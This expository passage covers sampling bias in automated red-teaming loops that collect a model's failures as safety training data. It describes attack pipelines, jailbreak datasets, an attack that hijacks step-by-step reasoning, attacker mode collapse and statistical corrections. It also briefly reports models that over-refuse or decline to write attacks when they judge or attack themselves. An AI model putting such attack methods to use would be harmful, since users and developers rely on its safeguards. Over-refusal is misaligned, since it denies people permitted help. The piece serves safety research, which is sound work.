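# Sampling bias when a model's own failures select its safety data

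## How a model comes to select its own safety data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, go through safety training before release. A common form is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished model on a comparatively small set of example conversations that show the behaviour they want. People used to choose most of these examples, partly through red teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. Software now does much of this searching, often on the same model that developers will later train on the examples.

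In the resulting cycle, a program attacks the model, turns the successful attacks into training examples, and then attacks the retrained model. This selection is adaptive, because the results so far determine which data come next. *CART* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, describes the approach as "let each test help choose the next one". It risks sampling bias, a systematic error that arises when the inputs a pipeline picks differ in make-up from the inputs a claim is about. A developer who calls a model safe for its users is making a claim about the requests those users will send, but the pipeline's data cover only the failures that one judge identified in one model, under the attacks somebody happened to try.

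### The loop, step by step

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, write the loop in a notation that fits many pipelines of this kind. Round *t* starts with the current model Mₜ, a pool Sₜ of requests that stand for risks in use, and a set of attack methods. Each method draws requests from the pool, reworks them into attacks and sends them to the model, sometimes adjusting an attack in response to the model's replies. This yields a collection Rₜ of pairs (x, y), where x is the attack and y the response. A judge, which can be a person but in these pipelines is usually another model, decides for each pair whether the response is unsafe. The pipeline then keeps

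Dₜ = { (x, y) in Rₜ : Unsafe(x, y) = 1 }

and drops every pair in which the model behaved well. In the published experiments the pool came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a request to get it past a model's safety training), and three automated attack programs did the reworking.

A list of failures needs corrections before it can serve as training data, because the recorded responses are the ones to avoid. One recipe in ReSI pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form and gives a fitting answer to each. The harmless requests are meant to prevent over-refusal, the habit of refusing acceptable requests. Another recipe has an expert model criticise the unsafe response and trains the target model to reproduce the criticism. A third uses reinforcement learning to reward safe answers instead of demonstrating them.

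The pipeline can mix these examples with older safety data and general material, such as worked mathematics problems, before fine-tuning the model on them. The new version replaces the old one only if it is safer on a validation set and any decline in following instructions and answering harmless requests stays within a small tolerance. If it passes, it becomes Mₜ₊₁ and the attacks begin again. The four models that Zheng and colleagues tested went through one to three rounds before no further candidate passed.

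The data Dₜ depends on the model Mₜ, the next model Mₜ₊₁ depends on Dₜ, and Dₜ₊₁ depends on Mₜ₊₁. An error in the first round, such as a judge missing one type of harm, can therefore affect every later round.

### A selection rule with two thresholds

The expression "Unsafe(x, y) = 1" does not specify how unsafe a response must be to count. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit thresholds. Its pipeline works on small models of one to two billion parameters and runs for 15 rounds. In each round it samples 1,000 prompts. One helper model expands each prompt into a new attack, and another disguises the prompt's intention. The target model then answers each disguised prompt several times. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, scores every answer for safety, and a second model scores it for helpfulness. The pipeline keeps a prompt if at least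 one of its answers scores below 0.58 for safety and above 0.2 for helpfulness.

The helpfulness condition presumably excludes offensive or garbled answers that would help nobody. Both numbers came unchanged from an earlier red-teaming paper, so they do not reflect anything specific to the models in this one.

When prompts are selected because at least one of their sampled answers is unsafe, the number of answers per prompt affects which weaknesses enter the data. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe answer with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then m attempts produce at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. A prompt that fails one time in twenty has a 5% chance of showing a failure in one answer, but about a 40% chance in ten.

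The prompts that pass the rule go back into the pool from which the next round draws. Once enough have accumulated, Saha and colleagues also use them to retrain the two helpers, which are fine-tuned from the target model itself. A separate test selects the target's own training examples from the same batch. The answers to a prompt must differ enough in safety or helpfulness for the pipeline to contrast them. A prompt to which the target gave equally bad answers every time would therefore influence the next attacks but add nothing to the target's training data.

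### Why developers collect failures this way

A model comes to select its own safety data mainly because its failures are rare. Before the new training, Safin-1, one of the models in the ReSI experiments, responded harmfully to 0.25% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. At that rate, a thousand requests produce two or three failures, and ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless, would presumably produce even fewer. H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's step-by-step reasoning, succeeded against the same model in 82% of cases. So a model can have serious weaknesses that plain requests almost never reveal.

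The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare items in a large collection. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) consider classifiers for rare kinds of text, such as hate speech against one religious group. If 1% of the documents belong to the class, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten examples, and an annotator has to read all 1,000 to find them. Similarly, when a developer collects a model's failures as training examples, each prompt the model handles correctly requires generating and judging a response but yields no example.

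Human red-teamers find good attacks, but according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), they cannot supply them in the volume and variety that training needs. Zheng and colleagues also note that safety training that worked for one version of a model does not necessarily work for the next, so a fixed collection of attacks goes out of date.

### What active learning contributes

Researchers developed active learning long before chatbots because labels were expensive. In active learning, the current model's state determines which examples somebody labels next. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual cycle. A model trains on a few labelled examples, an algorithm uses that model to pick the most informative items from a large unlabelled pool, an annotator labels them, and the model trains again. In a toy demonstration with 400 points in two overlapping clouds, a classifier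 trained on 30 random points reached 70% accuracy, while one trained on 30 points chosen for their closeness to its own dividing line reached 90%. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 new labels, accuracy was 81% with active learning and 73% with random selection.

Most methods choose examples by uncertainty, disagreement or diversity. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples the model is least sure about, which for a yes-or-no label means a predicted probability near 0.5. Disagreement sampling trains a committee of models on the same labels and picks the examples they disagree on. Settles reports that committees of two or three can be enough. Diversity sampling looks for examples unlike those already labelled. Core-Set, one of the methods that Silcock and Löwe compare, repeatedly takes the unlabelled document farthest from its nearest labelled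 or already chosen neighbour.

A pool of existing examples is no longer strictly necessary. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods in which a language model writes new examples, and sometimes their labels, so the search is not limited to a fixed set. The idea and its main hazard both predate language models. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a program generated images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. An attack generator can similarly drift towards prompts that make the model fail but that no user would ever type.

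Safety pipelines use the same cycle with a different selection criterion. Active learning chooses an example before its label is known and keeps the label regardless of what it is, whereas a failure filter acts after the model's response has been judged and keeps only the failures. Many pipelines do both, using earlier failures to help choose the next tests and then discarding the tests that the model passes.

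The two criteria also favour different prompts. A model may be uncertain about a borderline medical question and still answer it well, in which case an uncertainty rule would select the question but a failure filter would not. It may also give a dangerous answer with little uncertainty, and an uncertainty rule would miss that prompt. *Safety Instincts* (2025), however, starts from the observation that aligned models tend to refuse with low entropy, meaning little spread in the predicted words, and to answer harmfully with high entropy. Uncertainty can therefore help to find some failures, though it would still miss the confident ones.

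Under either criterion, the collected data no longer follow the distribution of the population from which the pool came. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes this bias as a drawback of active learning.

### What the model itself decides

A model can select its own safety data in several senses. In the mildest, it only supplies errors, which guide a separate attacker. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) raises the odds of reusing attack ingredients that succeeded, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) shows an agent the earlier failure rates before it proposes the next category of prompts. The target model doesn't write the attacks or judge the results, but a model with different weaknesses would have produced a different dataset.

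In other pipelines, the target model writes the prompts. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model rewrite seed prompts into attacks and then answer them, while a separate reward model scores the outcome. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that sharing one set of weights between attacker and defender can bias the exploration and weaken the attacks, and that in the worst case the attacker refuses to write any. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which a model could accurately diagnose why an attack had failed but remain unwilling to use the diagnosis to write a stronger one. Liu and colleagues did find that their self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against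 a fixed defender. That comparison supports letting the defender adapt, but it doesn't show whether sharing weights weakens the attacks.

The model can also judge the answers. In *SDGO* (2025), the model classifies each request and each of its own responses as harmful or safe, and it loses reward when it recognises a request as harmful but still produces harmful content. This trains the model to act on the harms it recognises, but a harm it does not recognise never counts as a failure. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) offers evidence that self-judging skews refusals. When the models judged themselves, the medical model Meditron-8B tended to refuse too much and Mistral-7B too little. An outside judge partly corrected both, but the researchers warned, based on the same experiments, that outside judges are not reliable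 for every model.

Few published pipelines use one model for all of this. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with an attacker, defender and evaluator that all start as Qwen3 models and are trained in turn. However, they remain separate models, and the evaluator learns from the majority votes of several outside expert models. If one model played all three roles without such outside input, a blind spot shared by the three roles would not show up in the data.

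### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a pool of 100,000 prompts that matches the expected use of a model. Most are ordinary questions. Some ask the model to play a role, and a few are in a language that the model's users rarely write.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts in the pool | Failure rate | Failures in the pool | Tests in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | 100 |
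| Role-play | 9,000 | 20% | 1,800 | 900 |
| Rarely used language | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 0 |
| All | 100,000 | 3.2% | 3,200 | 1,000 |

The three failure rates make up the model's failure profile. The developer knows neither these rates nor the overall rate of 3.2%, and has a budget of 1,000 tests for finding failures. Early tests find failures in role-play, so the pipeline runs most of its later tests there. By chance, none of the early tests is in the rare language, so the pipeline has no failures in that language that would lead it to test there later.

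The target distribution is the mix of inputs the developer wants to make a safety claim about. In this example, it is 90% ordinary questions, 9% role-play and 1% inputs in the rare language. The selection distribution is the set of probabilities with which the pipeline picks its inputs. It has ended up at 10% ordinary questions, 90% role-play and 0% inputs in the rare language.

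## How selection changes what is estimated and what is trained

At the failure rates in the table, the developer's 1,000 tests produce about one failure among the 100 ordinary questions and about 180 among the 900 role-play prompts, so the logged failure rate is about 18.1%. The true rate across the pool is 3.2%. The two rates differ because they are averages over different mixes of prompts, not because the judge made a mistake.

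### Two different averages

The quantity the developer wants is the population risk, the model's average loss over everything it will meet in use:

r = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct output, and the loss L measures how bad the model's answer is. The average is over the target distribution. If L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, r is the failure rate in use. Nobody can compute r exactly, so a developer estimates it from a pool of N inputs that resemble expected use. In the example, r is 3.2%.

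The loop computes the average loss over the M inputs it selected. Suppose group k makes up a share pₖ of expected use and a share sₖ of the tests, and fails at rate fₖ. The population risk is Σ pₖfₖ, but the loop's average tends towards Σ sₖfₖ. The error is the difference between them:

Σ (sₖ − pₖ) fₖ = (0.10 − 0.90) × 1% + (0.90 − 0.09) × 20% + (0 − 0.01) × 50% = 14.9 percentage points

Almost all of the error comes from the role-play term. If every group failed at the same rate, the error would be zero however uneven the selection was. Running more tests in the same proportions brings the estimate closer to 18.1% without reducing the error.

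Researchers have mostly left this bias uncorrected. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that built on a well-known 2017 method for active learning with image networks. Two of the papers acknowledged the bias, and none corrected it.

### Weighting each test by its chance of selection

The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each result by its prompt type's share of expected use divided by that type's share of the tests. An ordinary question gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and a role-play prompt gets 0.09 / 0.90 = 0.1. The one ordinary failure then counts as 9 and the 180 role-play failures count as 18, which makes 27 in 1,000, or 2.7%. That is much closer to 3.2%, and the remaining half point comes from the language group.

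Correcting selection bias requires knowing the selection probabilities. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that when an algorithm selects samples at random, with probabilities it sets itself, those probabilities give the exact bias and make an exact correction possible.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. In the example, a third of the corrected estimate comes from a single ordinary failure that counts nine times. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 ordinary questions produces a failure, which would lower the estimate to about 1.8%. Two failures among them would raise it to about 3.6%. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average, is about 0.9 percentage points. A plain random sample of 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.56 points and would need no correction.

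*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) used this idea to provide a guarantee for training. Some earlier active learners could fail to reach the best available classifier even with unlimited labels. In this paper's method, examples arrive one at a time. The algorithm computes a probability p for each example, based on the example and the labels so far, and obtains its label with that probability. Each labelled example enters training with weight 1/p, so one that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten examples.

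If p never falls below a positive minimum p_min, the weighted loss provably converges to the true loss for every candidate classifier at once, so the learner ends up with the best classifier in its class. In the worst case, it needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. This bound is loose. With p_min = 0.1, it allows 200 times as many labels, but in experiments with that minimum the method used fewer labels than ordinary training. On a census dataset, it reached 14.1% error with 40% of the labels, against 14.5% with all of them. On a letter-recognition dataset, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, with 13.8% error against 13.0%, and used 75% of the labels.

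### Drawing from a pool without putting prompts back

Red-teaming loops that start from existing prompts usually work with a pool rather than a stream. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) points out that a pool lets the algorithm look at all the candidates before setting their probabilities. But a pool also makes the simple weights incorrect, because a pipeline normally doesn't test the same prompt twice.

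Suppose a pool holds four prompts and only prompt A fails, so the true rate is 25%. A loop draws two of them and has a 70% chance of picking A first. The first weighted result averages 25%, which matches the true rate. On the second draw, A is available only in the 30% of runs in which the loop hasn't already taken it, so the second weighted result averages 7.5%. The mean of the two is 16.25%. The estimate falls further when the loop is better at finding failures early, because fewer remain for later draws. The effect is small in the running example, because 181 failures are only 0.18% of the pool, but it grows with the share of the pool's failures that the loop has already drawn.

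Farquhar and colleagues repaired this with two estimators. The first is the plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE. Write qₘ for the probability that the pipeline gave, at step m, to the prompt it picked. The m-th term of PURE is

aₘ = Lₘ / (N qₘ) + (1/N) × (the sum of the losses found before step m)

and the estimate is the average of all M terms. The first part is the usual weighted loss, which now covers only the prompts still in the pool. The second part adds back the losses that have left it. In the four-prompt pool, whenever the loop took A first, the second term includes the missing 1/4, and its average returns to 25%.

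PURE is unbiased but counts early results more heavily than late ones, even when every draw is uniformly random and there is nothing to correct. A loop that randomly tested 50 prompts from a pool of 100 would give its first result a weight of 1.49 and its last a weight of 0.51. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, removes this tilt. It averages vₘLₘ over the M tests, with the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 ]

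At step m the pool still holds N − m + 1 prompts, so a uniform draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The product (N − m + 1)qₘ is therefore the ratio of the prompt's actual selection probability to its probability under a uniform draw. If the draw is uniform, this ratio is 1, the square bracket is zero, and the weight is 1. An over-selected prompt has a negative bracket and a weight below 1, while an under-selected prompt has a weight above 1. The fraction (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction when the tests cover much of the pool. If the pipeline tests every prompt (M = N), all weights are 1 because a complete count needs no correction.

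On the first draw in the running example, a role-play prompt is ten times as likely to be picked as under a uniform draw, and its LURE weight is 0.109. An ordinary question is one-ninth as likely to be picked, and its weight is 8.92. These weights are close to the simple weights of 0.1 and 9 because the tests cover only 1% of the pool.

Both estimators are unbiased. LURE has lower variance under a mild condition, which holds, for example, if the weighted losses do not become more variable as testing continues.

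Farquhar and colleagues also showed that the best selection rule for measurement picks each prompt with probability proportional to its loss. For yes-or-no failures, this means drawing only prompts that will fail, each with equal probability. Both estimators then give exactly the pool's failure rate, however few prompts the loop tests. Nobody can follow this rule, because setting the probabilities requires already knowing how many failures there are. But it shows that a pipeline can both search for failures and measure their rate, provided it selects prompts with known probabilities.

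A developer who knows how often the model fails on each kind of prompt, but not which individual prompts it fails on, can still improve on random sampling. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) restates the practical version of the rule, which selects each input in proportion to the square root of its expected squared loss. With that knowledge, the rule would put about 66% of the tests on ordinary questions, 29% on role-play and 5% on the rare language. The standard error would be about 0.42 points, compared with 0.56 for random sampling. The loop in the example tests role-play so heavily that it measures the overall failure rate less accurately than random sampling would.

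### Prompts with no chance of selection

LURE and PURE are unbiased only if every prompt still in the pool has some chance of selection at every step. Farquhar and colleagues also worked out what happens otherwise. If the selection rule ignores a set I of prompts, both estimators have the same expected value:

r − E[ (1/N) × (the sum of the losses in I) ]

In the example, the ignored set is the language group, which has 500 failures in a pool of 100,000. The expected estimate is therefore 3.2% − 0.5% = 2.7%, the same as the weighted calculation gave. More testing under the same rule would not correct the missing 0.5 percentage points.

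The raw figure of 18.1% in the example overstates the risk, but a developer would probably notice that it looks implausibly high. The corrected figure of 2.7% looks reasonable but understates the risk, and the developer can't detect this from the log because it has no record of groups of prompts that the loop never tests. If all the untested prompts would have passed, the bias would be zero, but the developer could learn this only by testing some of them.

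Many selection rules exclude some prompts by design. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring prompt gives every other prompt zero probability of being selected at that step. A pipeline can avoid this by turning the scores into selection probabilities, so that high-scoring prompts are more likely to be selected but low-scoring ones still can be.

### A floor of random picks

A simpler remedy works with any selection rule. With a small probability ε (epsilon) the pipeline picks uniformly at random, and otherwise it follows its usual rule. If the usual rule gives prompt i the probability a(i), and n prompts are available, the new probability is

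q(i) = (1 − ε) a(i) + ε/n

This also limits the weights. If the pipeline samples with replacement, putting each prompt back after testing it, all N prompts are always available and each has a probability of at least ε/N. The importance weight 1/(Nq) then cannot exceed 1/ε. The same limit holds for LURE weights without replacement, because the product (N − m + 1)qₘ is at least ε, so the term in square brackets is at most 1/ε − 1, and the fraction in front of it is at most 1.

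With ε = 0.1, about 100 of the developer's 1,000 tests become random picks. The table shows the simple importance weights before and after the change.

| Kind of prompt | Share of expected use | Share of tests, loop alone | Weight | Share of tests, ε = 0.1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90% | 10% | 9 | 18% | 5 |
| Role-play | 9% | 90% | 0.1 | 81.9% | 0.11 |
| Rarely used language | 1% | 0% | none | 0.1% | 10 |

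The expected value of the corrected estimate is now 3.2%, but any single run can be far from it. On average, only one of the 1,000 tests is in the rare language, and 37% of the time none is. If exactly one is and it fails, it counts ten times and adds one percentage point to the estimate, twice the group's true contribution. The standard error is about 0.98 points, so these 1,000 tests estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 320 purely random ones would. However, the developer gets many more role-play failures than random sampling would find.

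A larger floor on the selection probability requires more tests but makes the estimates less variable. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance that is inversely proportional to the smallest selection probability, so halving the floor doubles the bound. Farquhar and colleagues used ε = 0.1 in one of their experiments, but there is no theoretical reason to prefer that value.

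### The correction on language models

Two groups have tried LURE on language models, with different results. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate the loss of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models on text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A surrogate model that takes little compute predicted where the tested model's loss would be high, and the pipeline used those predictions to choose which examples to label. The error of the estimate was typically 25–50% lower than with the same number of randomly chosen examples.

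When a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the tests on the film reviews, the method performed poorly because many of the dataset's labels were wrong. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. A method that selects examples where the model and label disagree will also select labelling mistakes. In a safety pipeline, the labels come from the judge, so a search for failures would similarly tend to collect the judge's false alarms.

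Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, that wrote free-text answers to benchmark questions. Neither of the two versions of LURE they tried beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. A question that was easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model had a low selection probability and therefore a very large weight, and a few such questions dominated the estimate. The estimator was still unbiased, but too noisy to be useful.

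Their alternative weights groups of questions instead of individual ones. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers differ in meaning. It then draws questions at random within each group and weights each group's average by the group's size. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, even one from a poor surrogate, as long as the pipeline tests at least one question from every group. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling.

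The running example has natural groups of this kind. If the developer drew prompts at random within each of the three groups and reserved some tests for the rare language, weighting the results by group size would be the only correction needed. However, this works only if someone knows the groups in advance.

### When correcting the bias makes a worse model

Training has the same problem as measurement. A training algorithm minimises the average loss over its examples, so if those examples are a skewed selection, it minimises the wrong average. Weighting each example's loss with LURE restores the intended objective, but Farquhar and colleagues found in 2021 that this improves some models but not others.

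Their first case was linear regression, fitting a straight line to points chosen from a pool of 101. The pool lay on a curve, with five points in a small cluster far from the rest. The selection rule favoured points far from those already chosen, so it picked too many from the small cluster, and the unweighted line tilted towards them. Across 1,000 repetitions, the weighted lines had lower loss on the whole population and came close to the best possible line after only a few points. The result also held under a different rule, which took the most distant point 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

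The second case was a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers made the task harder by giving 10% of the training images random labels and including 100 times as many zeros as nines. Training started with ten random images and added one at a time, favouring those whose labels were expected to give the most information about the network's parameters. After every three additions, the researchers trained separate networks with and without the correction. The corrected networks had slightly higher loss and slightly lower accuracy. In tests with pictures of clothing, a different kind of network, or balanced digits, the corrected networks did about as well as the uncorrected ones or slightly worse.

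To explain this, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias:

- **Statistical bias** comes from selection. The chosen examples are harder than typical ones, so the average loss on them is too high.
- **Overfitting bias** comes from training. A model fits the examples it has trained on better than new ones, so its loss on them is too low. Random selection does not prevent this.

For the straight line, overfitting was small and statistical bias caused most of the harm, so removing the bias helped. For the digit network, overfitting and statistical bias were similar in size and opposite in sign, so they partly cancelled, and removing the bias left the full effect of the overfitting. On this account, the skewed selection acted as a regulariser, meaning something that keeps a flexible model from fitting its training examples too closely.

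The explanation that overfitting bias cancels the statistical bias is disputed. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested it on a type of neural network that favours simpler functions when data are scarce, and so overfits less. On at least some of their nine regression datasets, the statistical bias was larger than the overfitting bias, so correcting for it should have helped, but it made no difference. They argue that the two biases cannot cancel, because overfitting shows up as variance, which adds to the error from other sources. In their view, the correction removes bias, but its uneven weights add variance, which offsets the benefit in flexible models. Straight-line models avoid this problem because a few points are enough to determine the line.

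Both accounts predict little benefit from the correction in flexible models. Steadier weights should make the correction more useful if Murray and colleagues are right, but not if the bias itself is helping.

The effect can also mislead researchers who compare methods. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) reports that one of two types of network trained on the digits performed better than the other without the correction and worse with it. Farquhar argues that removing the bias is the only sensible choice when measuring a finished model's failure rate, as opposed to training a model, because the finished model is no longer learning from the data and the bias cannot improve it.

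It's unclear how far these results carry over to safety training. Even the small language models in Saha and colleagues' experiments have more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the digit network, and they had already been trained before they were shown any failures. Their flexibility suggests that they should behave like the network. An example mostly changes a flexible model's behaviour on similar inputs, so a surplus of role-play examples would not necessarily worsen its answers to ordinary questions. But if training on harmful requests makes a model refuse harmless ones, as in over-refusal, then examples of one kind are changing behaviour on another, much as a distant cluster tilts a line. Only direct comparisons between language models trained on failures and on random examples can show which effect is stronger.

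Farquhar and colleagues add that, as a rule of thumb, correcting the selection matters less when the pool itself does not resemble the conditions of use, because that mismatch is the larger error. Many safety pipelines start from public collections of harmful requests, which differ greatly from ordinary traffic. Even perfect weights would make their data representative only of the collection.

### Why safety pipelines rarely have the weights

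All these corrections assume a fixed list of candidates and a known probability of selecting each one. Beygelzimer and colleagues state that their learner may choose from the examples it is given but may not create new ones. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker that writes its own prompts.

A developer could in principle calculate how likely the attacker was to write a given prompt, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it produces. But the weight also requires the probability that a user would send that prompt, which nobody knows. The two distributions may also barely overlap, because the attacker may almost never write the typical request of a parent or programmer. The weights would then be very large for a few prompts and close to zero for the rest.

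In pipelines that start from a pool, the difficulty arises after the first draw. In the ReSI loop of Zheng and colleagues, a developer could record the probability of drawing each original request, but the attack programs then rewrite that request, and the final prompt has no recorded probability. Saha and colleagues return successful attacks to the pool, so by round 15 the pool reflects 14 rounds of selection, and correcting for the last draw alone would not recover the original mix.

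The failure filter removes still more information, because a pipeline that saves only failures gives passed tests no chance of entering the data. Weights could at best make the 181 saved failures resemble the failures in the groups that the loop visited. In the example, each tested ordinary question stands for 900 in the pool and each tested role-play prompt for 10, so the saved failures would represent 900 failures on ordinary questions and 1,800 on role-play prompts. These weighted counts are useful for rebalancing a training set, but they cannot give a failure rate unless the pipeline has also counted the tests that passed.

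A developer might instead sort the attacks by kind and weight each kind's failure rate by its share of expected use, as in the calculation that gave 2.7%. That calculation worked only because the invented loop picked its role-play prompts at random from the pool. A real attacker writes role-play prompts to make the model fail. If 60% of those succeed, while users' own role-play prompts fail 20% of the time, the weighted estimate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 60% = 6.3%. Even with correct weights, the estimate for the two groups is more than twice the true 2.7%.

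## Which failures are missed and which are over-collected

In the running example, the loop never tests the rarely used language because none of its early tests happened to be in that language. More testing does not necessarily fix this. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with points on a line, in which the learner misses one small group at the start and never finds it, even with unlimited labels.

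### A group the learner never visits

The learner chooses a threshold on the line and labels every point to its left negative and every point to its right positive. The points lie in four groups, listed here from left to right.

| Group | Share of points | True labels | Labels under the best threshold | Labels under the learner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative | Negative | Negative |
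| Second | 5% | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | Positive | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Error | | | 2.5% | 5% |

No threshold classifies every point correctly. The best one lies between the first and second groups and misclassifies only the negative points in the third group. The learner ends up with a threshold in the middle of the third group, which misclassifies the whole second group and doubles the error.

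The problem starts with the first few labels, which are for randomly chosen points. Ten random points miss the second group 60% of the time, and about a third of the time they all come from the two outer groups. When that happens, the first threshold falls near the middle of the line, inside the third group. The learner next selects the unlabelled point closest to its threshold, which is also in the third group, as is every point it selects afterwards. More labels only show more precisely where in the third group the negative points end.

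The collected labels don't reveal the mistake. The learner is highly confident in its predictions for the second group, which lies far from the threshold, so it never requests a label that could prove them wrong.

Dasgupta (2011), in *Two faces of active learning*, traces the problem to committing to a single threshold. He describes an algorithm that instead keeps every threshold still plausible given the labels so far and requests a label for any point that those thresholds would label differently. After a few labels from the outer groups, every threshold between them is still plausible. These thresholds give the second group different labels, so the algorithm requests labels from that group. It also keeps the points it doesn't request labels for, giving each the label that all the remaining thresholds give it, so its training set has the same mix of points as the original data. A failure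 filter that drops every prompt the model handled well changes that mix.

### Random draws within clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy first sorts the unlabelled data into a tree, in which each cluster of similar points splits into two smaller ones. The learner starts with one cluster containing all the data and gets labels for random points. If the labels are mixed and the smaller clusters look more uniform, it replaces the large cluster with the smaller ones. It then draws mostly from clusters that are large and still mixed. On the line, a few draws show that the fourth group is almost entirely positive, so most later draws come from the other groups.

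The second group can't disappear under this scheme, because draws within a cluster are random. A cluster that looks uniform also keeps some chance of selection, because the rule uses an upper bound on the cluster's error, which a few matching labels can't reduce to zero. If the tree contains a division of the data into *m* nearly uniform clusters, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to *m*.

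Cluster-based sampling did well at finding rare classes. In a dataset of 43,500 examples from seven classes, the smallest class made up 0.014% of the data, or about six examples. Cluster-based sampling needed 880 labels to find at least one example of every class, while random sampling needed over 8,000.

Cluster-based sampling works only if the clusters match the labels. When Dasgupta and Hsu tried it on newsgroup posts, raw word counts produced poor clusters, and they had to represent the text differently before the method was useful. A red-teaming pipeline could have the same problem if it clusters prompts by topic but the model fails whenever a request has a certain form. Each cluster would then contain a few failures, and none would stand out.

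### Missed clusters in text

A learner can miss groups in real text collections in the same way. *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) describes a "missed cluster effect" in classifiers that pick out news articles on a subject. When the relevant articles form several separate clusters, a learner may refine its boundary around the clusters it has already found and miss the others entirely. A follow-up paper, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007), reports that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

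In the follow-up, active learning also produced a classifier for one news category that found only 54% of the relevant articles after 200 rounds, while a classifier trained on all the labelled examples found 77%. A developer could easily overlook this problem, because 83% of the articles the first classifier selected were relevant, and checking only those would have revealed little wrong. The 2006 paper gives evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias and identify which categories a classifier has really learned.

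Velipasaoglu and colleagues improved the search after 50 ordinary rounds by restricting the candidates to articles containing at least one of ten words typical of those already labelled. In the category just described, relevant articles were about 15 times as common among these candidates as in the whole pool, and the share of relevant articles found rose from 54% to about 69%. The average gain across 43 categories was much smaller, at 5.1% of the original share. The smallest categories gained nothing, which is discouraging for finding rare failures.

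*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) describes how a learner missed a class and later found it. The learner marked names in text, and the dataset was built so that a common type of name (kinds of tumour) never shared a sentence with a rare type (people). When the starting sentences contained no names, the learner missed the rare type for more than 4,000 labelled words and was confidently wrong about those names. It found them only when it mistakenly selected a few for labelling as uncertain examples of the common type. After that it learned the rare type quickly.

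In a biomedical dataset, 26% of the sentences containing the common type of name also contained the rare one, so a learner that requested labels for whole sentences picked up rare names along with the common ones and hardly suffered from the effect. Red-teamers may benefit similarly from having a judge read a whole conversation instead of a single answer, if different kinds of failure tend to occur together.

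Some later evidence is more reassuring. In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, a large study of deep text classifiers, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) found that choosing examples by uncertainty was robust to sampling bias and that the choice of starting examples made no difference. This may not carry over to language model failures, because a text classifier works with a fixed list of classes, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model can fail.

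### Attackers that settle on easy failures

Automated attackers can miss whole groups of failures for a different reason. Many of them use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for prompts whose answers a safety classifier scores as harmful. Once one kind of prompt works reliably, trying another usually earns a lower score, so the attacker keeps writing the same kind.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, observed this collapse in three existing methods, two of which their designers built to avoid it:

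- **REINFORCE**, which simply pursues the highest score, produced near-copies of one question about network security.
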